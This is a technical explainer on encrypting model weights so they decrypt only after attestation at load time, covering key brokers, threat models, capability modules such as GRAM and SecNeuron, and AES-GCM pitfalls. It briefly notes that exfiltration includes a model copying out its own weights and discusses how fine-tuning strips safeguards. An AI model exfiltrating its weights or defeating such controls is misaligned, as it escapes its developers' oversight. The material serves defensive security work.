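# Encrypted model weights that decrypt only after an authorisation check at load time

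## What it means to decrypt a model only at load time

Load-time decryption is meant to protect a machine-learning model from theft and unapproved use. The developer stores and ships all or a separable part of the model as ciphertext, and a separate service releases the decryption key only if a check succeeds when a machine tries to load the model. Someone who obtains a copy of the file therefore can't turn it into a working model unless they or their machine pass the check. The technique combines ordinary file encryption with confidential computing, a branch of hardware security that tries to keep a program's memory unreadable even to the people who run the computer.

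### What is in the file, and where it goes

The file contains the model's weights, which *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines as numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A large model has billions of them. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the readable file, suitable hardware and a description of the model's architecture can run the model.

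On a server without a gate, the weights file starts out on a disk or in cloud storage as data at rest. When the server fetches it over a network, it is in transit. The processor then reads the file into main memory and copies it across an internal connection to the accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory and does the arithmetic. The weights are then in use. Companies have encrypted data at rest and in transit for years, but that protection ends when the data is processed. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains this for customers' prompts, and *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) makes the same point about weights.

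In practice, encryption often stops protecting the weights before they reach the accelerator. Disk encryption normally unlocks the disk for the whole running operating system, so an administrator who copies the file from a live server gets readable weights. Network encryption ends at the receiving machine, and the weights usually sit unencrypted in main memory before the accelerator receives them.

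A gate keeps the weights encrypted on disk, across the network and in main memory until an approved program has the key. They must then be decrypted, because ordinary accelerators multiply unencrypted values. Some cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data, but they remain too slow for large language models, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). Every successful load therefore leaves plaintext weights somewhere, and much of the argument over these gates is about who can access them there.

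### The parts of a gate

*Authenticated encryption* hides data and reveals tampering. The software encrypts the file with a secret key and attaches a short tag computed from the key and the encrypted data. When decrypting, it recomputes the tag and rejects the file if anyone has altered it. AES-GCM is the usual example. The tag matters for models because someone who could change stored weights unnoticed could change how the model behaves.

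Most designs use two keys. The *data key* encrypts the weights, and the *master key* encrypts only the data key. The encrypted data key can be stored with the model because it is useless without the master key, which the authorisation check releases. To change the master key, the developer only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data key, not the 140 gigabytes of weights.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read its memory. Shah and colleagues write that the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt data leaving the processor for memory. AMD and Intel build TEEs into server processors, and NVIDIA builds them into GPUs from the H100 onwards. A virtual machine that runs wholly inside a TEE is a *confidential virtual machine*.

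Before releasing a key into such an environment, the developer needs to know what is running there. A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or firmware, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one byte of the original changes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a security chip that measures each stage of the server's start-up and reports a hash for the final result. In *attestation*, the hardware uses its own key to sign a report identifying the device and the measured software running on it. The report also includes a *nonce*, a new single-use number supplied by whoever requested the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as current.

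The *key broker* compares this evidence with a policy and a list of approved measurements, then releases or refuses the key. Attestation identifies the running software but doesn't assess its quality, so an approved program with a security hole still produces valid evidence. Some gates skip attestation and check only a licence or a login, which identifies the person asking but not the program that will receive the key.

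### The gate in five steps

1. **Encrypt.** The developer encrypts the weights with the data key, encrypts the data key with the master key, and gives the master key to the key broker.
2. **Request.** A loading program on the machine that will run the model finds the ciphertext and asks the broker for the master key.
3. **Check.** The broker examines the evidence that comes with the request and compares it with the policy.
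4. **Release.** If the evidence passes, the broker sends the key in a form that only the checked environment can open. If it fails, the broker sends nothing.
5. **Decrypt.** The loader recovers the data key, verifies the tag, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator.

Real systems split the work into more steps. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes seven steps from the request to the decrypted model, largely because different services collect the evidence, check it and store the key.

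Suppose one of a model's weights is 0.5. A common 16-bit number format stores it as the two bytes 38 00 (in hexadecimal). AES-GCM encryption uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bytes and combines them with the data, bit by bit. If the next two bytes of the stream are A7 4C, the encrypted file contains 9F 4C. A thief who copies the file and reads those bytes as a weight gets about −0.007. The billions of other weights are also wrong, so a model built from them produces noise.

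The thief cannot work out the original weight from the stolen bytes either. Depending on the stream of bytes used to decrypt it, 9F 4C could become any two-byte value, so the stolen bytes alone give no practical reason to prefer 0.5 to anything else. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to try. Installing the developer's loading program on a home computer doesn't help, because that computer cannot produce the evidence that the broker requires. The same file loads normally on the approved server. However, the encryption would have made no difference if the thief had copied the weights from that server's memory after step 5.

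### Four attackers

How much protection load-time decryption gives depends on the attacker. The easiest to stop is a thief who has only the encrypted file, taken from a lost backup disk or an open storage bucket. Against this thief, the protection is about as strong as the cipher, as long as nobody stored the key with the file.

The *host operator* administers the machine on which the model runs. An operator who controls the operating system, or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), can normally read any program's memory. Encrypting the file alone therefore achieves little, because the operator can copy the model once it has loaded. Protected memory is meant to prevent this. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a host administrator reading the virtual machine's memory among the attacks that NVIDIA's design blocks. It excludes physical attacks and side channels, which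 are leaks through things like timing or power use. Encryption also can't stop the operator from switching the machine off.

The *authorised customer* passes the check legitimately. In NVIDIA's division of roles, the customer decides what data enter the model and where the answers go, but never holds the keys or readable weights. Unlike the thief, the customer can query a working model. Many customers also run the servers themselves, in which case a developer should assume that one party has the powers of both customer and host operator.

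The last attacker is the *insider who controls keys or policy*. This person can get the key without breaking anything, by adding one measurement to the approved list so that the broker releases the key to a machine of their choosing. The logs will show a valid release. NVIDIA states that its design does not protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. Anthropic notes that the decision to trust an environment ultimately rests with the key server, and is exploring arrangements in which outside parties validate the code and run their own key servers.

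Two gates with the same five steps can protect against different attackers. NVIDIA's design treats the host's operating system and hypervisor as hostile. Anthropic's design puts a small trusted loader in a separate virtual machine and assumes that most of the surrounding inference software might be compromised, but it relies on computing providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. Anthropic says it chose this approach because ways of sharing encrypted memory between a host and an accelerator were not yet well established. A developer's claim that "the weights are encrypted until load" is therefore incomplete unless the developer also says whom the encryption is meant to keep out.

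### What the gate does not do

The effects of the authorisation check are easily confused with those of other restrictions, such as refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training changes the weights, so anyone who has them can try to train it away. Shah and colleagues note that fine-tuning (a short round of further training) is often enough to remove such safeguards, which is one of their main reasons for wanting to keep weights secret.

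Account checks run on the developer's own server. Shah and colleagues discuss asking for government identification, reviewing a user's past queries, and giving vetted users a version of the model with a dangerous capability while everyone else gets a version without it. These measures work only if users go through the server, which someone running a stolen copy never contacts.

A gate acts earlier than refusal training, before the model is usable, and does not screen requests. Once loaded, a gated model without refusal training will help with an attack on a power station as readily as with a cover letter. The loader could combine both kinds of control. Anthropic mentions, as a possible later addition, a loader that requires a signature from a safety classifier before it runs the model on a request.

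A digital signature on a model file lets the recipient confirm who produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not hide the file's contents, and a signed but unencrypted model loads on any machine that can hold it. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers uses files that are both signed and encrypted.

### Why developers want one

The best-known early statement of the idea is OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published on 3 May 2024. It starts from the problem that weights are worth little unless they are on connected machines that serve users or support research, where they have to be decrypted. Owners of other valuable digital secrets can often take them offline. Cryptocurrency holders can use "cold wallets", for example, and the authorities that vouch for websites can isolate their root keys from the internet.

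OpenAI proposed six security measures, the first of which was trusted computing for accelerators. GPUs would prove cryptographically that they were genuine. Weights would stay encrypted until a system staged and loaded them on the GPU, which would help protect them if an intruder had broken into the host or the storage. In the fullest version, developers would encrypt weights for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs, so that only hardware belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. OpenAI called confidential computing on GPUs "nascent", noted that older versions on ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities, and said that success was far from certain.

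A year later, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a sequence of defences that starts with limiting who can access the weights and for how long, then hardens the surrounding systems. They add encrypted processing because attackers or insiders can get past some traditional measures. They expect protected hardware to be easier to adopt for running a finished model than for training one, since training needs larger changes to infrastructure and engineers find it harder to debug what they cannot see. That suits what they consider the most likely target, the weights after training is complete. It also leaves a gap, because attackers may get in through research infrastructure and the credentials for it, according to OpenAI.

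Load-time decryption also has a commercial motive. A hospital or bank may want to run a model on its own machines to keep its records in-house, while the developer wants to keep the weights secret. According to NVIDIA, an ordinary cloud service protects only the developer's weights, and openly released weights protect only the customer's data. It presents its reference architecture for deploying proprietary models, which runs a gated model in protected memory, as a way to protect both. NVIDIA sells the hardware this requires, so its claims deserve the same scrutiny as any vendor's.

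The law gives developers some reason to protect model weights but doesn't prescribe a method. California's act requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists vulnerability to model theft among the sources of systemic risk, and its definition of exfiltration includes a model copying out its own weights.

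Since OpenAI's proposal, NVIDIA has built confidential computing into a third generation of its hardware. Fortanix (2025) has launched a platform with NVIDIA for customers' own premises that releases keys only after the hardware passes attestation. In September 2026, OPAQUE introduced the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

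## Choosing what to encrypt: a whole model or one capability

The simplest option is to encrypt the whole model. A more ambitious one is to encrypt only the part that carries a dangerous or valuable capability, such as advanced virology. Anyone could then download and run the rest, but only approved users would get the encrypted capability. This works only if the rest of the model can't do advanced virology by itself, which is hard to arrange.

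### Where to draw the line

A language model's weights are arranged in layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer has an attention part, which carries information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text through thousands of units called neurons. The model file stores the weights as named arrays called *tensors*. A developer can encrypt every tensor, a few tensors, individual neurons, or extra components alongside the original layers.

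If the whole model is encrypted, the developer doesn't have to work out what an attacker could do with an unencrypted part. But permission becomes all or nothing, so a hospital that needs help with diagnosis also gets any knowledge of malware in the model. Every machine also has to decrypt the entire model into memory, which *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes as impractical on phones and similar devices. This matters little on a server, where the accelerator has to hold the whole readable model anyway.

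A developer can also disable a whole model by withholding a small, essential part of it, which is convenient if the file format encrypts each tensor separately. Ahn and colleagues do something close to this. They break each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength, and move the four strongest into a small add-on that only key holders can restore. The damaged matrices ship without it. In this state, Llama 3's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 8,793, and GPT-2 kept repeating a quotation mark and the letter "a". Restoring the add-on returned the models to their original performance.

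This method leaves most of the weights readable, which gives an attacker a useful starting point for restoring the model. Ahn and colleagues scored how well pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, matched their prompts. The original model scored 0.267 and the locked version scored 0.118. One pass of fine-tuning over 100,000 samples raised the locked version's score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. They aim for practical resistance to such attacks and don't claim cryptographic security.

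The remaining options encrypt only the weights for one capability. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that modifies a finished model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to each matrix it modifies. A developer could leave virology text out of the main model's training, train an adapter on it, and encrypt only the adapter. A *capability module* is a block of extra neurons trained alongside the main model from the beginning to learn one subject. The developer can also find the neurons that matter most for a task in an ordinary finished model and encrypt those. This requires no new training, but ordinary training does nothing to confine a task to a particular group of neurons.

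Some designs build access control into the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes weights that a key rearranges to unlock higher tiers of ability, and *Locket* (2025) attaches adapters that block features a client isn't authorised to use.

### The condition for gating one capability

An adapter, a module or a set of neurons can serve as a *capability unit*, a separately stored part without which a given ability is absent or weak. Encrypting the unit withholds the ability only if the rest of the model lacks it and is hard to retrain to have it. For example, even perfect encryption of a virology module does not withhold the ability if the unencrypted weights can answer the same questions or can quickly be trained to do so.

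As long as the cipher holds, someone who has the encrypted unit and the rest of the model can do no more than someone who has the model with that unit deleted. Experiments that delete parts of models, or leave subjects out of their training data, are therefore directly relevant to gates even when they involve no encryption.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence against removing an ability after training. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They first used RMU, an *unlearning* method that adjusts a finished model to disrupt its handling of a topic. Fine-tuning on 13 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text restored the model to the level of an ordinary one. Models that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million tokens to reach that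 level, or 92 million if the researchers had also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The researchers' own method, which trains biology into designated neurons and attention heads and then zeroes them, also required 92 million.

Leaving data out of training, known as *data filtering*, has also worked in larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which a small company or a determined individual could afford, so the result doesn't show how the models would fare against a government with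 thousands of GPUs.

An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a paper abstract containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, blocked this, but no defence they tried worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They note that if the text is easy to find, a person could read it without the model, so the model may add little.

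Retraining a larger model takes more compute, but probably not in proportion to its size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning almost entirely restored the ability that filtering had removed, and that larger models required more compute. For medical text, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that the fine-tuning compute required shrinks as a share of the original training compute. Both results can hold if the compute needed for an attack grows more slowly than the compute needed to train the model. A developer who uses ten times as much compute for training may therefore not make retraining ten times harder for an attacker.

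Developers may be able to make a missing capability harder for an attacker to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also repeatedly pushed the model away from medical knowledge during training. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model as they needed when the developer had only filtered the data.

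### How GRAM gives each capability its own module

Filtering produces a remainder that meets the condition fairly well, but no separate unit to encrypt. A developer who wants to offer virology to one customer and cybersecurity to another has to train a separate model for each. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method meant to produce the same set of models from one training run. The research company AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic.

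They begin by sorting the training text into a large general dataset, the *core*, and a small dataset for each sensitive subject. They then widen every MLP layer of an untrained transformer. Next to the usual large MLP they place one small MLP per subject, and the small MLPs for one subject, across all layers, make up its module. If x is the layer's input, the layer computes

output = m₁·E₁(x) + m₂·E₂(x) + … + mₙ·Eₙ(x)

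Here E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to Eₙ belong to the subjects. Each m is 1 if its part is running and 0 if it isn't. The core always runs, so m₁ is always 1. If virology (E₂) is the only subject running, the layer outputs E₁(x) + E₂(x).

Training works through the text in batches. For each batch the model predicts the next token, and the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should change to reduce the error. In ordinary training every weight then moves. GRAM restricts which ones do:

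1. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module both help make the prediction. The virology module always updates. The shared weights, which include the core MLPs and the attention parts, update only some of the time.
2. On a core batch, the shared weights always update. Occasionally the program also switches on one randomly chosen module and updates it, so that the core learns to work whether or not modules are present.
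3. A module that is switched off for a batch contributes nothing and does not change.

Knowledge of virology therefore accumulates mostly in the virology module. To remove it after training, the developer sets that module's indicator to 0 or deletes its weights. Roland and colleagues gave a small story-writing model an opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside his home. With the "alien encounters" module on, the model wrote that the boy met a small glowing alien, and without it, that he saw tiny robots working in the fields.

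In the main experiment of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights were frozen for only about half of the batches of sensitive text, although the paper's simplified account has them frozen for every such batch. The general weights were therefore trained directly on some virology text, which matters to anyone who plans to publish them.

### The compute ratio

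Roland and colleagues measure knowledge by *loss*, a model's error in predicting text. Losses are hard to compare between subjects because some text is more predictable and each reduction in loss takes more training than the one before. They therefore convert losses into amounts of training.

They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They fit a curve to these points, which lets them look up the training step at which the baseline had any given loss. The *compute ratio* of another model on a subject is

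(the step at which the baseline matched that model's loss) ÷ (the step that corresponds to the baseline's final loss)

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the baseline did at step 6,000. The compute ratio for virology is then 0.6. The ratio should be about 1 for a subject the model retains, and would be 0 if a subject were perfectly removed.

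No method gets close to 0, because a model trained without virology papers still learns English and some science. In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues trained 26-million-parameter models on children's stories and treated four of the 48 topics as sensitive. They compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA and the unlearning method MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics.

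| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. A little fine-tuning almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal. But a model with a ratio of 0.77 still knows a lot about the topic. "Removed" here means that the model does about as well as one that never saw the topic, and such a model does quite well on children's stories.

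### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The core data were 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. Each of the four sensitive subjects had about 40 million tokens. Three consisted of papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a specialised or proprietary codebase. Roland and colleagues put general papers in the core so that a module's gains wouldn't come merely from learning how scientific papers are laid out.

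The comparison covered five configurations, one with all four subjects removed and four that each kept one subject. Filtering required a separate training run for each configuration, while GRAM required one run for all five. GRAM and LoRA both came close to the filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. With its module on, GRAM's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for LoRA.

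To test whether removal would survive an attack, the researchers fine-tuned the reduced models on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from each removed subject, roughly 1.3% of what each module had trained on. They made up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the best result. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted the attack about equally well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

Half a million tokens is a small amount of text for an attack. O'Brien and colleagues used hundreds of times as much, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger effort would partly restore even a filtered model. Their test rules out an easy way to recover the missing ability, but it is much weaker evidence for the second half of the condition, that retraining should be costly.

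LoRA did so well here that a developer might reasonably prefer it, since adapters are familiar and easy to add to a model. But Roland and colleagues found two advantages for GRAM, one of which is that its modules can be combined. Virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, whereas switching on all four LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every subject. One GRAM run therefore gives 16 usable combinations, and a customer with two permissions could receive two modules. The advantage seems to come from the training procedure, because in a test at 100 million parameters, GRAM worked about equally well when its modules were LoRA adapters.

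The other advantage appears when labels are missing, as they usually are in web-scale data. Roland and colleagues tested this on 400-million-parameter models by removing the labels from half the training text. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general, so the main model trained on unlabelled virology. For GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled batches and updated all the weights. After they removed the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM lost a little general performance, scoring 0.96 against 0.99. To get this result, the researchers had to shrink the modules from about 10% of the usual MLP width to 1.25%.

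Roland and colleagues think that once labelled text has made a module specialise, similar unlabelled text mostly changes that module. Shilov and colleagues had seen this effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million tokens of the Spanish left unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish module, the rest of the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

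In the GRAM test, however, the researchers chose which labels to remove. A real classifier would more often miss the passages that don't look like virology, and those might not reach the virology module. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

They also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The fixed fine-tuning attack also recovered less, partly because the same half-million tokens were a smaller share of the larger models' training data. These comparisons are always with a full model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which matters to a developer worried about what an attacker could do with the public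 core.

The largest model Roland and colleagues tested is far smaller than frontier models, and they ran the two biggest sizes only once each. They measured text prediction but didn't test whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. They also don't know whether instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

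### Encrypting a GRAM module

Roland and colleagues propose switching GRAM's modules on and off on the developer's own servers, or deleting them before releasing a model. GRAM does not encrypt the modules. Encrypting each module and shipping it beside an unencrypted core is an inference from their design, and they did not test it. The design suits this approach because the modules are separate blocks of weights, the core already works without them, and each module could have its own data key and release policy.

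The encrypted part would also be small. In the 800-million-parameter model, a module has 640 neurons in each of 24 layers, and each neuron has 1,600 incoming and 1,600 outgoing weights. This gives about 49.2 million parameters, which take up about 98 megabytes at 16 bits each, compared with about 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-million-parameter model. All four modules take up about 390 megabytes. In the 5-billion-parameter version, one module would take up about 700 megabytes, compared with 10 gigabytes for the model. Giving a customer access to another subject would mean releasing one key and decrypting one small file.

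Encrypting only a small module also has drawbacks. If the core is public, a leaked copy of the 98-megabyte module completes the model for everyone who has downloaded the core. Publishing the core also gives attackers unlimited time to retrain it, whereas someone who steals a fully encrypted model has nothing to retrain. The developer can't take the core back if a better retraining method appears later.

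A developer who plans to publish the core should probably train it more strictly than Roland and colleagues did. Using the children's stories, they varied how often sensitive text updates the shared weights. Under the strictest setting, where it never did, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.78. When sensitive text always updated the shared weights, the ratio was 0.89, and fine-tuning restored nearly everything, raising it to 0.97. The strict setting lowered general performance from 0.97 to 0.90 and performance on kept topics from 1.04 to 0.88. Their 800-million-parameter experiment used a middle setting, which makes sense for a developer who keeps the whole model on its own servers, but a developer who publishes the core has more reason to accept the lower performance.

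### SecNeuron: encrypting neurons in a finished model

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts parts of existing models. It is meant to let a developer encrypt a model once and give everyone the same file to download. A hospital's key would then decrypt the neurons for medical questions, and a software company's key those for code.

To choose the neurons, they run sample text from each task through the model and record how strongly each neuron responds on average. A neuron that responds strongly to everything is a poor candidate, because locking it would damage every task. They therefore give each neuron a score for each task:

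score = (average response on this task) − λ × (highest average response on any other task)

The number λ sets how heavily a neuron is penalised for responding to other tasks. For example, if λ = 1, a neuron that averages 0.9 on code and 0.8 on health would score 0.1 for code, while one that averages 0.5 on code and 0.1 on health would score 0.4. The second neuron is selected first, although it responds less strongly to code. Selection continues down the list until the chosen neurons account for a set share of the total score. Wang and colleagues report that about 15% of neurons per task is enough to control that task.

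Some neurons still end up on more than one list. SecNeuron treats each overlap as a group with its own key. With two tasks, health and code, there are four groups: neurons for health only, for code only, for both, and for neither. Each added task can double the number of groups. A customer with permission for either task gets the key to the shared neurons, so that locking code doesn't damage the model's performance on health. Anyone with at least one permission also gets the neurons that are on no list. Someone with no permission can't read any of the encrypted neurons.

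Permissions use attribute-based encryption. Each group of neurons has an encrypted key with a rule attached, such as "institution is a hospital and licence is valid". The developer gives each customer a secret key based on the customer's attributes, which decrypts only the group keys whose rules those attributes satisfy. The loader then decrypts the permitted neurons and removes the rest from the network. Encrypting OPT-6.7B, an older open language model, took 137 seconds. Changing a customer's permissions required sending 694 bytes, whereas providing a separately encrypted model would have required sending another 6.4 gigabytes.

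Wang and colleagues then measured how often the partly decrypted model predicted the next token correctly. These are some of their results for OPT-6.7B, in percent:

| Tasks locked | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 60.7 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 55.9 |
| Health | 25.7 | 60.6 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 55.4 |
| Email and code | 46.3 | 28.9 | 25.0 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| Email, code and stories | 45.6 | 28.0 | 24.8 | 62.2 | 23.5 |
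| All | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Locking one task barely affected the others. Locking email and code together lowered maths accuracy by almost four percentage points, more than Wang and colleagues' headline figure of a 2% loss. Some locks were also weaker. In one configuration of the larger Gemma-2-27B, the model still predicted 51% of code tokens with code locked, down from 82%. Prediction accuracy can overstate the remaining ability, since much of any text is easy to guess. Given one example prompt that might produce ransomware, the locked Gemma model wrote no meaningful code. Across a dataset of malicious code, accuracy fell from 59% to 15%.

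Wang and colleagues did not report the most important test, which is whether a customer could restore a locked task by fine-tuning the neurons already open to them. They argue that recovering a locked task would mean searching through 2^128 possible keys. But that search is for recovering the original neurons, and an attacker needs only new ones that do the same job. Like unlearning, SecNeuron starts from a model that learned every task in the ordinary way, and unlearned models have quickly relearned what was removed. Until someone runs the test, a developer has little reason to think that SecNeuron meets the second half of the condition.

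Customers can also combine the parts of the model they can each decrypt. If one is authorised to use the model for health and another for code, they can assemble a model that does both, and a group with every permission between them can rebuild the original. Wang and colleagues treat this as outside their main threat model and suggest combining SecNeuron with a TEE.

Implementers should also check how the system uses AES-CTR, an encryption mode that has no tag for detecting tampering. AES-CTR encrypts successive counter values to produce a stream of random-looking bytes, and the published algorithm starts the counter at the neuron's index. Unless the software keeps the index and the counter in separate fields, neighbouring neurons with the same key would share most of their stream, and someone comparing their ciphertexts could learn about the weights.

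### Entangled capabilities

SecNeuron can lock a task only if the task depends on enough neurons that no other task needs. Wang and colleagues state this requirement explicitly and advise against trying to separate abilities as similar as writing Python and writing Java. Overlap can also limit GRAM. Roland and colleagues write that clean separation may be impossible with any method if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

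Biology partly overlaps with medicine and chemistry. When Shilov and colleagues removed only biology articles from the training data, the model still learned some biology from articles on medicine and chemistry. It was also worse at the neighbouring sciences than an unfiltered model, presumably because biology helps with medicine. When they removed the medicine and chemistry articles too, the model knew less biology but also less medicine and chemistry. Their method of training biology into designated parts of the model gave a better compromise, but it slowed general training by about 6%.

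Facts are probably easier to separate from the rest of a model than skills are. O'Brien and colleagues removed between 8% and 9% of their documents under the stricter filter and saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but their tests mostly asked factual questions. Someone planning an attack may also need help troubleshooting an experiment or adapting a method. Those tasks draw on general reasoning, which the developer wants to make available to every user.

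Cybersecurity looks harder still. Its GRAM module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the core's training data included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module removes what it learned from the papers but leaves the core's programming ability. A model that is good at finding software bugs for honest programmers will also be good at finding them for an intruder, and no experiment so far has put that skill in its own module. To withhold it, a developer would have to encrypt the whole model or make the open part worse at programming too.

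## Encrypting the weight file

After choosing which tensors to protect, the developer encrypts them in a form that a loader can still decrypt quickly. The ciphers are standard. Most of the difficulty comes from the size of the models and from the data that must accompany the weights, such as wrapped keys, authentication tags and access rules.

### What AES-GCM takes and returns

AES is a cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key, and AES-GCM is a method for applying it to longer data. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specified the method for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Encryption takes four inputs:

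- **The key**, which is at least 128 bits long.
- **The plaintext**, in this case the weights.
- **A nonce**, usually 96 bits long, which can be public but must be different each time the same key encrypts something. It has nothing to do with the nonce in attestation, except that both are for single use.
- **Additional data**, which stays readable but which nobody can change unnoticed. A tensor's name could go here.

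Encryption produces a ciphertext the same length as the plaintext, plus a tag of up to 128 bits. Decryption takes the key, nonce, additional data, ciphertext and tag, and returns the plaintext, or an error if the tag doesn't match.

AES-GCM makes its stream of random-looking bytes by encrypting a series of 16-byte blocks. With a 96-bit nonce, each block consists of the nonce followed by a 32-bit counter, which goes up by one every time. The counter has 2^32 values, of which 2^32 − 2 are available for data, so one message can contain at most (2^32 − 2) × 16 bytes, or about 68.7 gigabytes (32 bytes short of 64 GiB). In a longer message, the counter would reuse values and the stream would repeat.

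A 140-gigabyte model therefore needs at least three messages. In practice developers use much smaller ones, partly because a loader shouldn't use any decrypted data until it has checked the message's tag. If one tag covered 60 gigabytes, the loader would have to decrypt all 60 before it could use the first weight.

### What happens if a nonce repeats

If a developer encrypts two tensors with the same key and nonce, the cipher combines both with the same stream of bytes. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.5 (38 00 in hexadecimal) combined with the stream bytes A7 4C to give 9F 4C. If the weight in the same position in the other tensor is 0.25 (34 00), its ciphertext is 93 4C. Combining the two ciphertexts bit by bit cancels out the stream and gives 0C 00, the same result as combining the two original weights. A thief who knows one weight can therefore calculate the other without the key.

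An attacker could realistically know some of the weights, because many proprietary models are fine-tuned versions of public ones and some of their tensors may be unchanged. A developer could also make this mistake by encrypting an update with the old key and nonce. Anyone with both files could then see which weights had changed.

Repeating a nonce also stops the tags from working, because Dworkin explains that an attacker can then probably work out a secret value that AES-GCM uses to calculate them. With that value, the attacker can alter the ciphertext and attach a valid tag, and if they know the original weights, they can choose the new ones. Dworkin considers unique nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret, and requires the chance of a repeat to be no more than one in 2^32. Random 96-bit nonces meet this requirement for up to 2^32 encryptions under one key.

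For systems that can't guarantee unique nonces, the IRTF, a research body for internet technology, suggests AES-GCM-SIV, a variant of AES-GCM that leaks far less if a nonce repeats. It encrypts at about two-thirds of AES-GCM's speed but decrypts at within 5% of it. This suits model weights, which the developer encrypts once and customers decrypt at every load. NIST announced in March 2024 that it would revise its 2007 specification of AES-GCM, and has asked for comments on variants suited to very high speeds.

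### A data key for each tensor

A simple way to avoid reusing a nonce with the same key is to encrypt every tensor with a new random data key. Even if two tensors got the same nonce, their different keys would give them different streams. The master key then encrypts, or *wraps*, only the data keys. Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, has 707 tensors, so its data keys would take up about 23 kilobytes at 32 bytes each.

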